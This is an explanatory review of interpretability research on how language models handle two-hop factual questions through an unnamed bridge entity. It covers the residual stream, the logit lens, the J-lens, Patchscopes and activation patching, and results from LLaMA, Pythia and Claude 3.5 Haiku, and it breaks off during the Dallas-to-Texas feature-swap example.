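# The unnamed bridge entity in two-hop factual recall by language models

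## Two-hop questions and the entity that is never named

Two-hop factual recall is the task of answering a question that joins two facts through an entity the question does not name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a language model should complete with "Lula". One way to do this is to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt does not name, and then retrieve his mother's name. A model that does this has to represent Stevie Wonder somewhere among the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. Much of the research on two-hop recall involves looking for that representation and testing whether the answer depends on it.

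Yang and colleagues write a fact as a triplet $(e, r, e')$, made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity. They keep to facts with a single answer, or with one best-known answer, so that the relation behaves like a function and $r(e) = e'$. The example then comes to

$$r_1(e_1) = e_2, \qquad r_2(e_2) = e_3, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3,$$

where $r_1$ is "singer" and $r_2$ is "mother". The song "Superstition" is the source entity $e_1$, Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity $e_2$, and Lula is the target entity $e_3$. The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" is the descriptive mention, which picks out the bridge entity without naming him. Getting from the description to Stevie Wonder is the first hop; getting from Stevie Wonder to Lula is the second. The one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" has the same answer and needs only the second fact.

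With chain of thought, a model may write out the intermediate step, such as "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", before it answers. The second hop then becomes an ordinary one-hop question, because the name is now in the text. In latent reasoning, the model answers without writing this step. This is harder, and models that answer both one-hop questions correctly often fail the two-hop question that combines them.

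### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as little more than the identity of the token there. Every layer then adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the update at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ in a form equivalent to

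$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests thinking of the directions in this vector space as sliders. Each one stands for some property, and the attention and MLP parts of each layer push the sliders up or down.

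Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP computes its output at each position from the vector at that position alone. A mask limits attention so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, "Superstition" comes after "singer", so the vector at the token "singer" holds no information about the title, however many layers the model has.

After the final layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Anything the model computes at other positions can affect the answer only if it reaches this last position, which is called the answer position or, in some papers, $t_2$.

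### How a model recalls one fact

The standard account of one-hop recall comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied two small, older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", with "Apple" as the answer, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. They then blocked attention from the answer position to chosen tokens over a window of several layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The answer position therefore takes in the relation before the subject.

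By the time information about the subject moves to other positions, much of it has gathered at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step to the vector there, well before the final layer, and examined the highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across many subjects, close to half of the top fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a much larger share than at other positions. The information naturally gathers at the last token because only from there can attention reach all the subject's other tokens. It comes mostly from the early MLPs. Setting the MLP updates to zero over ten consecutive early layers reduced the share of subject-related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

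In the last step, attention selects which information to move to the answer position. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to that position had the model's eventual answer as its top-scoring word. That word ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent item. Beckmann illustrates the whole process with an idealised example, "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP merges the two into a single feature for the person. That feature triggers stored associates such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls, and a second attention step moves the relevant ones to the last position.

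Later work supports this outline but revises most of the details. The division of labour varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds factual associations concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. The order of events has needed less revision. According to *Relation Before Entity* (2026), the relation gains control over the output at the final position 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity does, a gap of 31 to 44% of the network's depth, although information about the entity is available at its own token from the earliest layers. Some information also reaches the answer position without passing through the subject. For facts that change with time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026)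 describes two parallel routes, both of which are used in most questions. In one, the date modifies the vector at the subject's last token, and in the other, the answer position reads the date directly.

The most thorough revision is by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers have to process an entity before the model can answer, using 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from some layer onwards and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Across the prompts, this was on average between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in LLaMA and around layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Then they tried to skip layers below that point, filling the skipped ones with vectors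 from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need the skipped layers for this fact.

The entity had to pass through several layers for the model to recall the fact, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. In Qwen, 79% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in LLaMA. For about four prompts in five in both models, the search found a second, different set of layers that also produced the right answer. These backup paths were typically longer and ended much deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether a model ever uses them without intervention. Another of their results complicates the view that the model first builds up the subject's representation and then reads from it. When they gave the later layers only the finished entity vector and used Bill Gates's vectors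 in all the earlier ones, LLaMA failed in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%. The rest of the computation evidently draws on earlier versions of the entity's vector too.

### One vector for each position

In the standard account, "Chicago Bulls" counts as a fact about Michael Jordan because it is represented at the token "Jordan". This position matters if a vector inside a network is a weighted sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, as researchers commonly assume, because such a sum doesn't record how the features relate to each other. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck would get the same vector. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives another example of this old problem. The features red, green, apple and pear have the same sum whether they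 describe a red apple with a green pear or a green apple with a red pear.

A transformer avoids much of the difficulty of tracking which attribute belongs to which entity by keeping a separate vector at each position. In "The apple is red. The pear is green.", the model can store redness at the tokens of the first sentence and greenness at those of the second. Even if each vector is an unordered bag of features, the model needs no explicit marker to tie an attribute to its entity as long as each vector describes only one entity. Models also use markers, however. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives evidence for "binding IDs", vectors that a model adds to an entity and to its attribute so that it can match the two later. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds several kinds of binding signal on the entity tokens, including order of mention. Both papers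 study entities that the text names, so there are tokens at which the model can store the markers.

The prompt contains no token for the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, so the model has no position dedicated to him where it can collect his attributes, and the causal mask limits where else it can do so. The tokens "mother" and "singer" come before the title and cannot attend to it. Ignoring quotation marks, the last token of the title is the first position where the model has both "the singer of" and "Superstition" available. This is the description position, which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) call $t_1$ in *Hopping Too Late*. They define it as the last token of the source entity and add in a footnote that it is also the last token of the first hop. In their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the word "Imagine" ends both the song title and the description of John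 Lennon.

According to the account of one-hop recall, the song's attributes should collect here. If the model also resolves the singer here, two entities share one vector. "Superstition" has a year of release and Stevie Wonder has a year of birth, and both have a genre and a country of origin. A plain sum of these attributes would contain two years without indicating which belongs to the song and which to the singer. A question about the singer's mother avoids this ambiguity because songs do not have mothers, but a question about the singer's country could just as easily retrieve the song's country.

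There are ways around this. The model might resolve the bridge entity at the answer position, on the word "is", which has no entity of its own to accommodate. Or it might keep two entities apart inside a single vector. Wattenberg and Viégas describe how that could work: fix two different matrices $A$ and $B$ and store the pair $(x, y)$ as

$$r = Ax + By.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, the directions $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are nearly perpendicular, so later layers can read the two entities separately by taking the inner product of $r$ with one or the other. Each matrix acts as a slot. The drawback is that every feature has two versions, one per slot, and a circuit that has learned to read "born in Michigan" in the first slot will not detect it in the second.

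Something like these slots does exist. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each described over four sentences, and trained classifiers to read the characters' traits from the vectors at the full stops. At the end of a sentence about the second character, the classifiers could recover both that character's trait and the first character's. The two sets of classifier weights were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model was not using the same code for both. The slot for the earlier character helped with questions about how neighbouring characters relate, such as who came after Alice, but played no detectable part in plain questions of fact, such as which character is tall.

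Bogdan and Lindsey also tested models on sentences that all but force them to attach two facts to one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at identifying who did what, and several much larger models made frequent mistakes, although nearly all of them were close to perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, so the difficulty is not inherent to the architecture. This is only an analogy for two-hop questions, but if anything the bridge entity poses a harder problem, because it has no tokens in the prompt for the model to attend to, while Alice does.

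### Reading a vector and editing it

Finding the bridge entity requires some way of reading a vector that was never meant for human readers. The simplest is the logit lens, the method behind the "Iron Man" word list. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

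Yang and colleagues use the lens to measure the first hop. They take the vector at the end of the descriptive mention and record the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the bridge entity's name, here the beginning of "Stevie Wonder". Because the absolute score of one token means little, they compare it with the score after changing the description to "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", neither of which refers to him. The lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is a fair approximation near the end of the network but a poor one near the beginning.

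The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Suppose someone nudges the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a very small amount. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at all later ones. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

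$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; s \ge t}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $p$ runs over the prompts, $t$ over the positions in each prompt, and $s$ over position $t$ and all later ones. The readout then maps the vector through $J_\ell$ before the usual output step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

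When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that a vector tends to make the model produce, now or later, across all kinds of contexts. A related method, the tuned lens, fits its matrices to match the model's eventual output, so on two-hop questions it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate step. The basic J-lens gives only single tokens, which is awkward for an entity called "Stevie Wonder". In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens's output is mostly noise.

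Patchscopes has the model generate a description of what a vector encodes, which replaces the word list. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a general framework that includes the logit lens as a special case. In the version that Biran and colleagues use, the researcher runs the two-hop prompt and saves the vector at the description position. A second prompt lists a few names, each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". The researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one and lets the model continue the text. If the model writes that John Lennon was an English musician, the saved vector encoded John Lennon.

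This test works in early layers where the logit lens returns nothing useful, but it is lenient. Biran and colleagues insert each vector at every layer of the second prompt in turn, sample three continuations per layer, and count a single correct name as a success. In a 32-layer model, that gives each vector nearly a hundred chances. The inserted vector also passes through further layers before the model writes anything, so some of the computation that identifies the entity may happen after the transfer.

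All three methods show what someone can decode from a vector, but the model may not use that information when it answers, and it may use information that the methods fail to decode. Bogdan and Lindsey's classifiers recovered Alice's trait from the tokens about Bob, yet when the researchers replaced the vectors at those tokens with ones that encoded a different trait for Alice, the model's answer about whether anyone in the list was tall hardly changed. Wattenberg and Viégas had argued that this should be expected wherever a network keeps several versions of a feature, because the version that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that causes it. Hochman and colleagues applied Patchscopes along the paths that their models needed for one-hop recall and could decode the entity's full name in only 13% of cases in LLaMA and 9% in Qwen, even though the models retrieved the right attribute.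 Failure to decode the bridge entity is therefore weak evidence that the model never found it.

Showing that the model uses a piece of information requires intervention, and the main technique is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one or more internal vectors with vectors from another run, and lets the run continue. Suppose the first prompt asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" and the second asks for the mother of the singer of "Thriller". If moving the vector at the description position from the second run into the first changes the answer from Lula to Katherine, the name of Michael Jackson's mother, then the answer depends on that position at that layer. Repeating the test across layers and positions shows where the information that affects the answer is at each stage. Patchscopes also inserts a vector, but into an unrelated prompt,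 so it doesn't show how the model used that vector in the original one.

For the bridge entity, patching a whole vector is a blunt instrument. The vector at the description position may hold both the song and the singer, and the patch moves both. A changed answer shows that something at this position mattered without showing which of the two it was. The J-lens allows a finer edit. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the lens directions for two words, say the names of two singers, and let $V = [v_s \; v_t]$. The researcher computes how strongly each is present, $c = V^{\dagger} h$ (with $V^{\dagger}$ the pseudoinverse of $V$), and exchanges the two values:

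$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. Everything in the vector at right angles to the two directions stays as it was. If the answer now follows the new singer, the case that the model was using the bridge entity is much stronger than any readout could make it. An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Models have backup routes to the same fact, as Hochman and colleagues found, and when an edit disables one route another may take over.

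## Where the bridge entity appears inside the model

The first layer-by-layer maps of two-hop recall in large pretrained models date from 2024. Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the description position in three sizes of LLaMA 2, an open model family from Meta. Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes at the description and answer positions in LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia, an open family built for research. In the resulting picture, the bridge entity appears at the end of its description in the early layers, and the target entity appears at the end of the prompt some layers later. Later studies still start from this picture, although the models are now old and have at most 70 billion parameters.

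### Recall at the end of the description

Yang and colleagues built their dataset from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. The dataset contains 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "birth city of novel's author", each with a matching one-hop prompt. They favoured well-known entities, but many of the facts are still obscure (one prompt asks for the father of the author of *The Tale of Two Bad Mice*). They also did not restrict the analysis to questions the model could answer, so some of the failures may occur because the model lacks the relevant facts.

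They call their logit-lens measure of the first hop the entity recall score. For a two-hop prompt $\tau$ and a layer $\ell$, it is

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2,\tau) = \log\,\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{\ell}_{t_1})\big)_{e_2^{(0)}},$$

where $t_1$ is the description position and $e_2^{(0)}$ is the first token of the bridge entity's name. For each prompt they drew a random replacement for the source entity and, separately, a replacement for the relation from a prepared list. At every layer they then counted how often the original description gave a higher score than the altered one. If the description made no difference, the share would be 0.5.

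Relation substitution is the stricter of the two tests. Changing "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of" keeps the title "Superstition" in the prompt, so any fall in the score for Stevie Wonder has to come from the change in relation. If "Superstition" is changed to "Thriller" instead, the score could fall simply because the model associates the word "Superstition" with him, whatever the prompt asks about the song. Some of the relation replacements are awkward, though. For a country identified by its capital, one is "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital", a phrase the model could well associate with Croatia anyway.

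With entity substitution, the original description scored higher in 71% of prompts at the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, 72% at 13 billion and 78% at 70 billion. With relation substitution, the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%. The first hop therefore improves with model size, and in the largest model most of the effect remains under relation substitution, where the title stays the same.

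In the 7B model, entity substitution works best at layer 31, the last of the model's 32 layers (Yang and colleagues count from zero). At that layer, the score is the probability that the model would continue "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" with Stevie Wonder's name. No later layer remains in which attention could carry information to the answer position, so anything the lens detects at layer 31 cannot affect the answer. Relation substitution works best at layer 20, which leaves eleven layers in which the model could still use the bridge entity.

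Success rates also vary widely between types of question. In the 70B model, 34 of the 52 types exceeded 80% with entity substitution and 38 did so with relation substitution. Eleven types exceeded 80% in all three models with both substitutions. One of these asks for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, where entity substitution succeeded in 97%, 92% and 100% of prompts in the three models.

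Part of the variation may come from the score itself, because it covers only the first token of a name. This works tolerably for "Stevie Wonder", but other bridge entities in the dataset, such as *The Jungle Book* and the University of Mumbai, have names that begin with words a model might predict for many other reasons. Yang and colleagues checked the score indirectly by placing a comma after the description, where a writer might naturally add the name ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). In most of the middle and late layers of the 7B model, raising the score tended to make the name more likely after the comma. This supports the score as a measure of recall in those layers but provides little evidence about the early ones.

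### Does more recall bring the answer closer?

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's answer to the two-hop prompt with its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let $p$ be the probability distribution over the next token after the two-hop prompt and $q$ the distribution after the one-hop prompt. The consistency score is the negative of their cross-entropy, averaged over both directions:

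$$\text{CnstScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log q_i .$$

A score closer to zero means closer agreement. Unlike checking for the right answer, comparing whole distributions can detect that the model used Stevie Wonder even when it has the wrong name for his mother, because it can give the same wrong name in response to both prompts. As a check, Yang and colleagues put the sentence "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" before the two-hop prompt. The scores rose, as they should if the measure tracks use of the bridge entity.

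They then adjusted the vector at the description position in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest,

$$h(\alpha) = h^{\ell}_{t_1} + \alpha\,\nabla \text{EntRec},$$

and calculated whether the consistency score begins to rise as $\alpha$ moves up from zero. By the chain rule, its slope at that point is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\text{CnstScore}\,\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla \text{CnstScore} \cdot \nabla \text{EntRec},$$

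with both gradients taken at the same vector. The slope is positive when the two gradients lie less than 90 degrees apart. In other words, the prompt passes if a slight push towards Stevie Wonder is also a slight push towards the answer that the model gives about Stevie Wonder. Unrelated directions would pass half the time, and a model with random weights did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a middle layer the lens gives the first token of "Stevie Wonder" a probability of 0.002 after "the singer of 'Superstition'", so the entity recall score is $\log 0.002 \approx -6.2$. Replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller" lowers the probability to 0.0001 and the score to $-9.2$; replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist" lowers them to 0.001 and $-6.9$. Because both replacements lower the score, the prompt passes the first-hop test each time, even though the probability of that token at this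 layer is only 0.2% with the original prompt.

Now suppose the model answers "Lula" with probability 0.6 to the one-hop prompt and 0.2 to the two-hop prompt, and treat all other words as a single alternative. The consistency score is about $-0.945$. If a small push towards Stevie Wonder raises "Lula" from 0.20 to 0.25 in the two-hop case, the score rises to $-0.881$, and the prompt passes the second-hop test too. It would also have passed if "Lula" had risen only to 0.2001, because both tests depend on the direction of a change and not its size.

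The second-hop test succeeded in at most 64% of prompts for the 7B model, 65% for the 13B model and 61% for the 70B model. The number of question types with a success rate above 80% fell from ten in the smallest model to five in the largest. Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but showed no matching gain on this test. Yang and colleagues connect this with an earlier observation that single-hop accuracy improves faster with model size than multi-hop accuracy.

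These modest figures may understate how much the models use the bridge entity, because the push follows the logit lens. The logit lens gives the direction that makes the model output a word, which may differ from the direction that later tokens use. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared logit-lens and J-lens directions on one-hop questions about capitals, using Google's Gemma-3-4B. Swapping one country for another at the country's token changed the answer to the new country's capital in 73% of cases with J-lens directions, but in only 2% with logit-lens directions at the same layer. If LLaMA-2 has a similar mismatch, Yang and colleagues were pushing partly in the wrong direction.

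Finally, they counted the prompts that passed both tests at the same layer. If each test independently had a 50% chance of passing, 25% of prompts would pass both. With entity substitution, the rate was 46% for the 7B model and did not increase with model size. With relation substitution, it was 38% at 7B and 43% at 70B. The joint count adds little evidence that the two hops work together in a typical prompt, because first-hop successes in 71% of prompts and second-hop successes in 64% would coincide in about 45% even if they were unrelated.

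The evidence is stronger for some types of question. Prompts of the type "The national anthem of the country with Zagreb as its capital is named" passed both tests 66 to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the substitution. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64%, the rate expected if prompts passed each test independently 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two-hop route exists but depends heavily on the type of question. They add that their numbers may be a lower bound, because they tested one position and one layer at a time, and a model could distribute the computation across several.

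### The order of events

Biran and colleagues investigated where each entity first appears, starting with questions that the models could answer. Their dataset has 82,020 two-hop queries, also from Wikidata. To build it, they chose well-documented entities as bridges, then found one fact that leads to each bridge and another that leads from it.

The researchers removed queries that a model could answer correctly without both facts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they tested two shortened prompts. A model might complete "The spouse of the performer is" with some famous name, and it might complete "The spouse of Imagine is" correctly because "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often occur together. If either shortened prompt produced "Yoko Ono", they dropped the query for that model. Between 70,000 and 74,000 queries remained, depending on the model.

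From these they took queries that the model answered correctly and whose first fact it could also complete on its own, such as "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon". They capped each type of bridge entity at 100 queries to keep the sample balanced. The final sets are small, ranging from 172 queries for Pythia 12B to 656 for LLaMA 3 70B, but since the model can complete the first fact in every query, a failure to find the bridge entity can't be explained by that fact being missing from the model.

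Biran and colleagues then applied Patchscopes to the vectors from every layer and recorded the first layer at which the entity was readable. For correctly answered queries, the table gives the share in which the entity was readable at any layer and the mean layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at description position | Bridge entity at answer position | Target entity at answer position |
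|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

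In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the description position before the target entity appears at the answer position. The bridge entity appears between about a seventh and a third of the way through the network, and the target entity between about 38% and 51%. This order is the main evidence that early layers turn "the performer of Imagine" into John Lennon and later layers turn John Lennon into Yoko Ono. The gap between the two appearances is about nine of 40 layers in LLaMA 2 13B, but fewer than four of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B.

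However, the means include only successful decodings, and the bridge entity and the target may be decoded from different queries. In the LLaMA models, Patchscopes failed to decode the bridge entity at the description position in 37 to 54% of correctly answered queries. The readout may have failed in some of these cases, and in others the model may have reached the answer without the bridge entity.

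Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, repeated the procedure with GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and also looked at individual questions. They used MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with up to four hops. For two-hop questions, the average order was the same as before. In Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared at the last token of the source entity around layer 5, and the target entity appeared at the answer position around layer 10. But among the 258 two-hop questions for which both entities were readable, the target appeared before the bridge entity in 37%.

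With four hops, even the average order reversed in Llama 3. The final answer appeared at the answer position at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that the model can recall the answer from the context as a whole, without completing each hop first. They also note that the reversals could be an artifact, because vectors from very early layers tend to make Patchscopes produce random text, which often mentions countries and cities, and some of those happen to be right. The two averages were nearly equal, at 5.8 and 5.9, after discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question, while a filter applied within each question preserved more of the difference.

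They could also often read the target entity at the last token of the source entity, which makes the division of labour between positions less clear. In Llama 3, it appeared there at a mean of layer 5.2, barely after the bridge entity. Whether a model can work out the answer at this position depends on the prompt's word order. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the word "spouse" comes before the title, so all the necessary information is available by the end of the title. In "The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of", from Yang and colleagues' dataset, the model cannot work out the answer at "Ubik" because the question about a birthplace comes later.

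### How early the bridge entity is really there

The two 2024 studies report different depths for the bridge entity, and much of the difference comes from their readout methods. In LLaMA 2 7B, the logit lens separates true descriptions from altered ones best at layer 20 or at the very end, whereas Patchscopes first recovers the bridge entity around layer 9. Biran and colleagues charted successful decodings in LLaMA 2 13B by the layer each vector came from and the layer they inserted it into, and found two clusters. Vectors from early layers worked when the model could process them further, while vectors from late layers worked almost only when inserted after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. The bridge entity was therefore present in the early layers, but in a form that the model's output step could not yet turn into the name.

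The layer at which the bridge entity seems to appear depends as much on the threshold as on the instrument. In Zahedi and colleagues' example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the J-lens ranks "Texas" highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34, but doesn't rank it first there until layer 28. The first hop would therefore count as early if a high ranking is enough, but very late if "Texas" has to be the top word.

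When Patchscopes finds the bridge entity at an early layer, though, the result deserves some suspicion, because one success at any insertion layer is enough. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured how much such a rule can inflate the method's score. They trained a Llama model on biographies of fictional people with randomly assigned tastes, then used Patchscopes to look for those tastes in the model's vectors. The method found the right favourite sport for 24% of people and the right board game for 27%. They then ignored the vectors and asked an ordinary Llama model the question once for every layer, again counting one correct reply as a success. This scored 19% on both. There are only so many sports, so repeated guesses will sometimes include the right one. A bridge entity such as France or the United States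 can also be guessed by luck, though John Lennon is much harder.

Li and colleagues also found that the reading model can supply the answer itself. They gave the reading model facts about invented people. The model under study had never learned these facts, but Patchscopes still produced correct attributes in 24 to 50% of cases, depending on the attribute. In two-hop work the same model fills both roles, so the reading model always has access to the fact that John Lennon recorded "Imagine". Given a vector that encodes only the song, it could write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon, and a simple search for his name would count that as finding the bridge entity.

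As *Patchscopes* points out, moving a vector to another prompt cuts it off from its original context, so the model reading it cannot attend to the words "the performer of". That model can still add its own stored information about the song. Yang and colleagues' relation substitution addresses this problem more directly, because it keeps the song title but changes the description so that it no longer refers to the singer. The results support the view that the description itself raises recall of the bridge entity, most clearly at 70B, but they come from the logit lens and so cannot confirm the earliest layers in which *Patchscopes* finds the name.

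### From the description to the answer position

If the model identifies John Lennon at "Imagine" and gives its answer at "is", information has to pass from the first position to the second. Biran and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the answer position to the description position over seven consecutive layers at a time. When the model then lost the correct answer, they concluded that those layers had been carrying information it needed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the answer position in two ways, by checking whether it was the top word in the output of an attention or MLP sublayer and by using Patchscopes.

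At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78 to 97% of correctly answered queries. On average, the first detection came in the middle layers, such as around layer 13 of 32 in LLaMA 2 7B and layer 29 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. The percentages combine all three methods, so they do not give the success rate of the blocking test alone. For LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes alone recovered the bridge entity at the answer position in 34% of cases, compared with 82% for the three methods combined.

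Blocking, like patching a whole vector, affects information about the song as well as the singer. A model that went directly from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono without representing John Lennon would also fail under blocking, because it would still need to read the title. Only the two readouts give evidence about the bridge entity specifically, and they are subject to the doubts about decoding already described.

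Biran and colleagues also checked whether the output of an attention or MLP sublayer at the answer position had the model's eventual answer as its top word. Among correctly answered queries, MLP outputs did so in 18 to 69% of cases and attention outputs in 10 to 29%, and the MLP figure was higher in all six models. In one-hop recall, Geva and colleagues had found that attention supplied the answer directly in about two thirds of GPT-2's prompts. The larger role of the MLPs in two-hop recall fits the idea of a second lookup at the answer position, in which attention brings in the bridge entity and an MLP supplies the answer. However, the two studies used different models and counting rules, and the MLP figure exceeded half only in LLaMA 2 13B.

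The bridge entity, such as John Lennon, also appears at the answer position in 34 to 75% of correctly answered queries, but the model may not use it there for the second hop. In LLaMA 2 7B and the two Pythia models, it appears there before the target on average, which is consistent with such use. In LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the target appears first, by about five layers in the 70B model, which is odd if the target depends on the bridge entity at that position. A readable bridge entity also does not guarantee a correct answer. When the models knew both facts but got the two-hop question wrong, Patchscopes could still find the bridge entity at the description position in 41 to 78% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues could read the intermediate state or country at the answer position too, but found that the model did not use it there.

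## Which copy of the bridge entity the model uses

When a researcher can read the bridge entity at two positions, changing one copy at a time shows which of them the answer depends on. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe the best-known example of such an edit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". If it got there by way of Texas, replacing Texas with California inside the model should produce "Sacramento".

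### From Texas to California

To find something to replace, Lindsey and colleagues built a second model that imitates Haiku but has 30 million "features" in place of the neurons in its MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They grouped related features by hand and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", activated features that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut from the question to the answer operated alongside this chain.

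The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also tested the chain in Haiku itself. Each test suppressed one group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected a group that promotes capitals in general, and the model named the capital of some other state. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the general group and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the general group directly made the model continue with words that were not capitals.

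For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, although some places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention.

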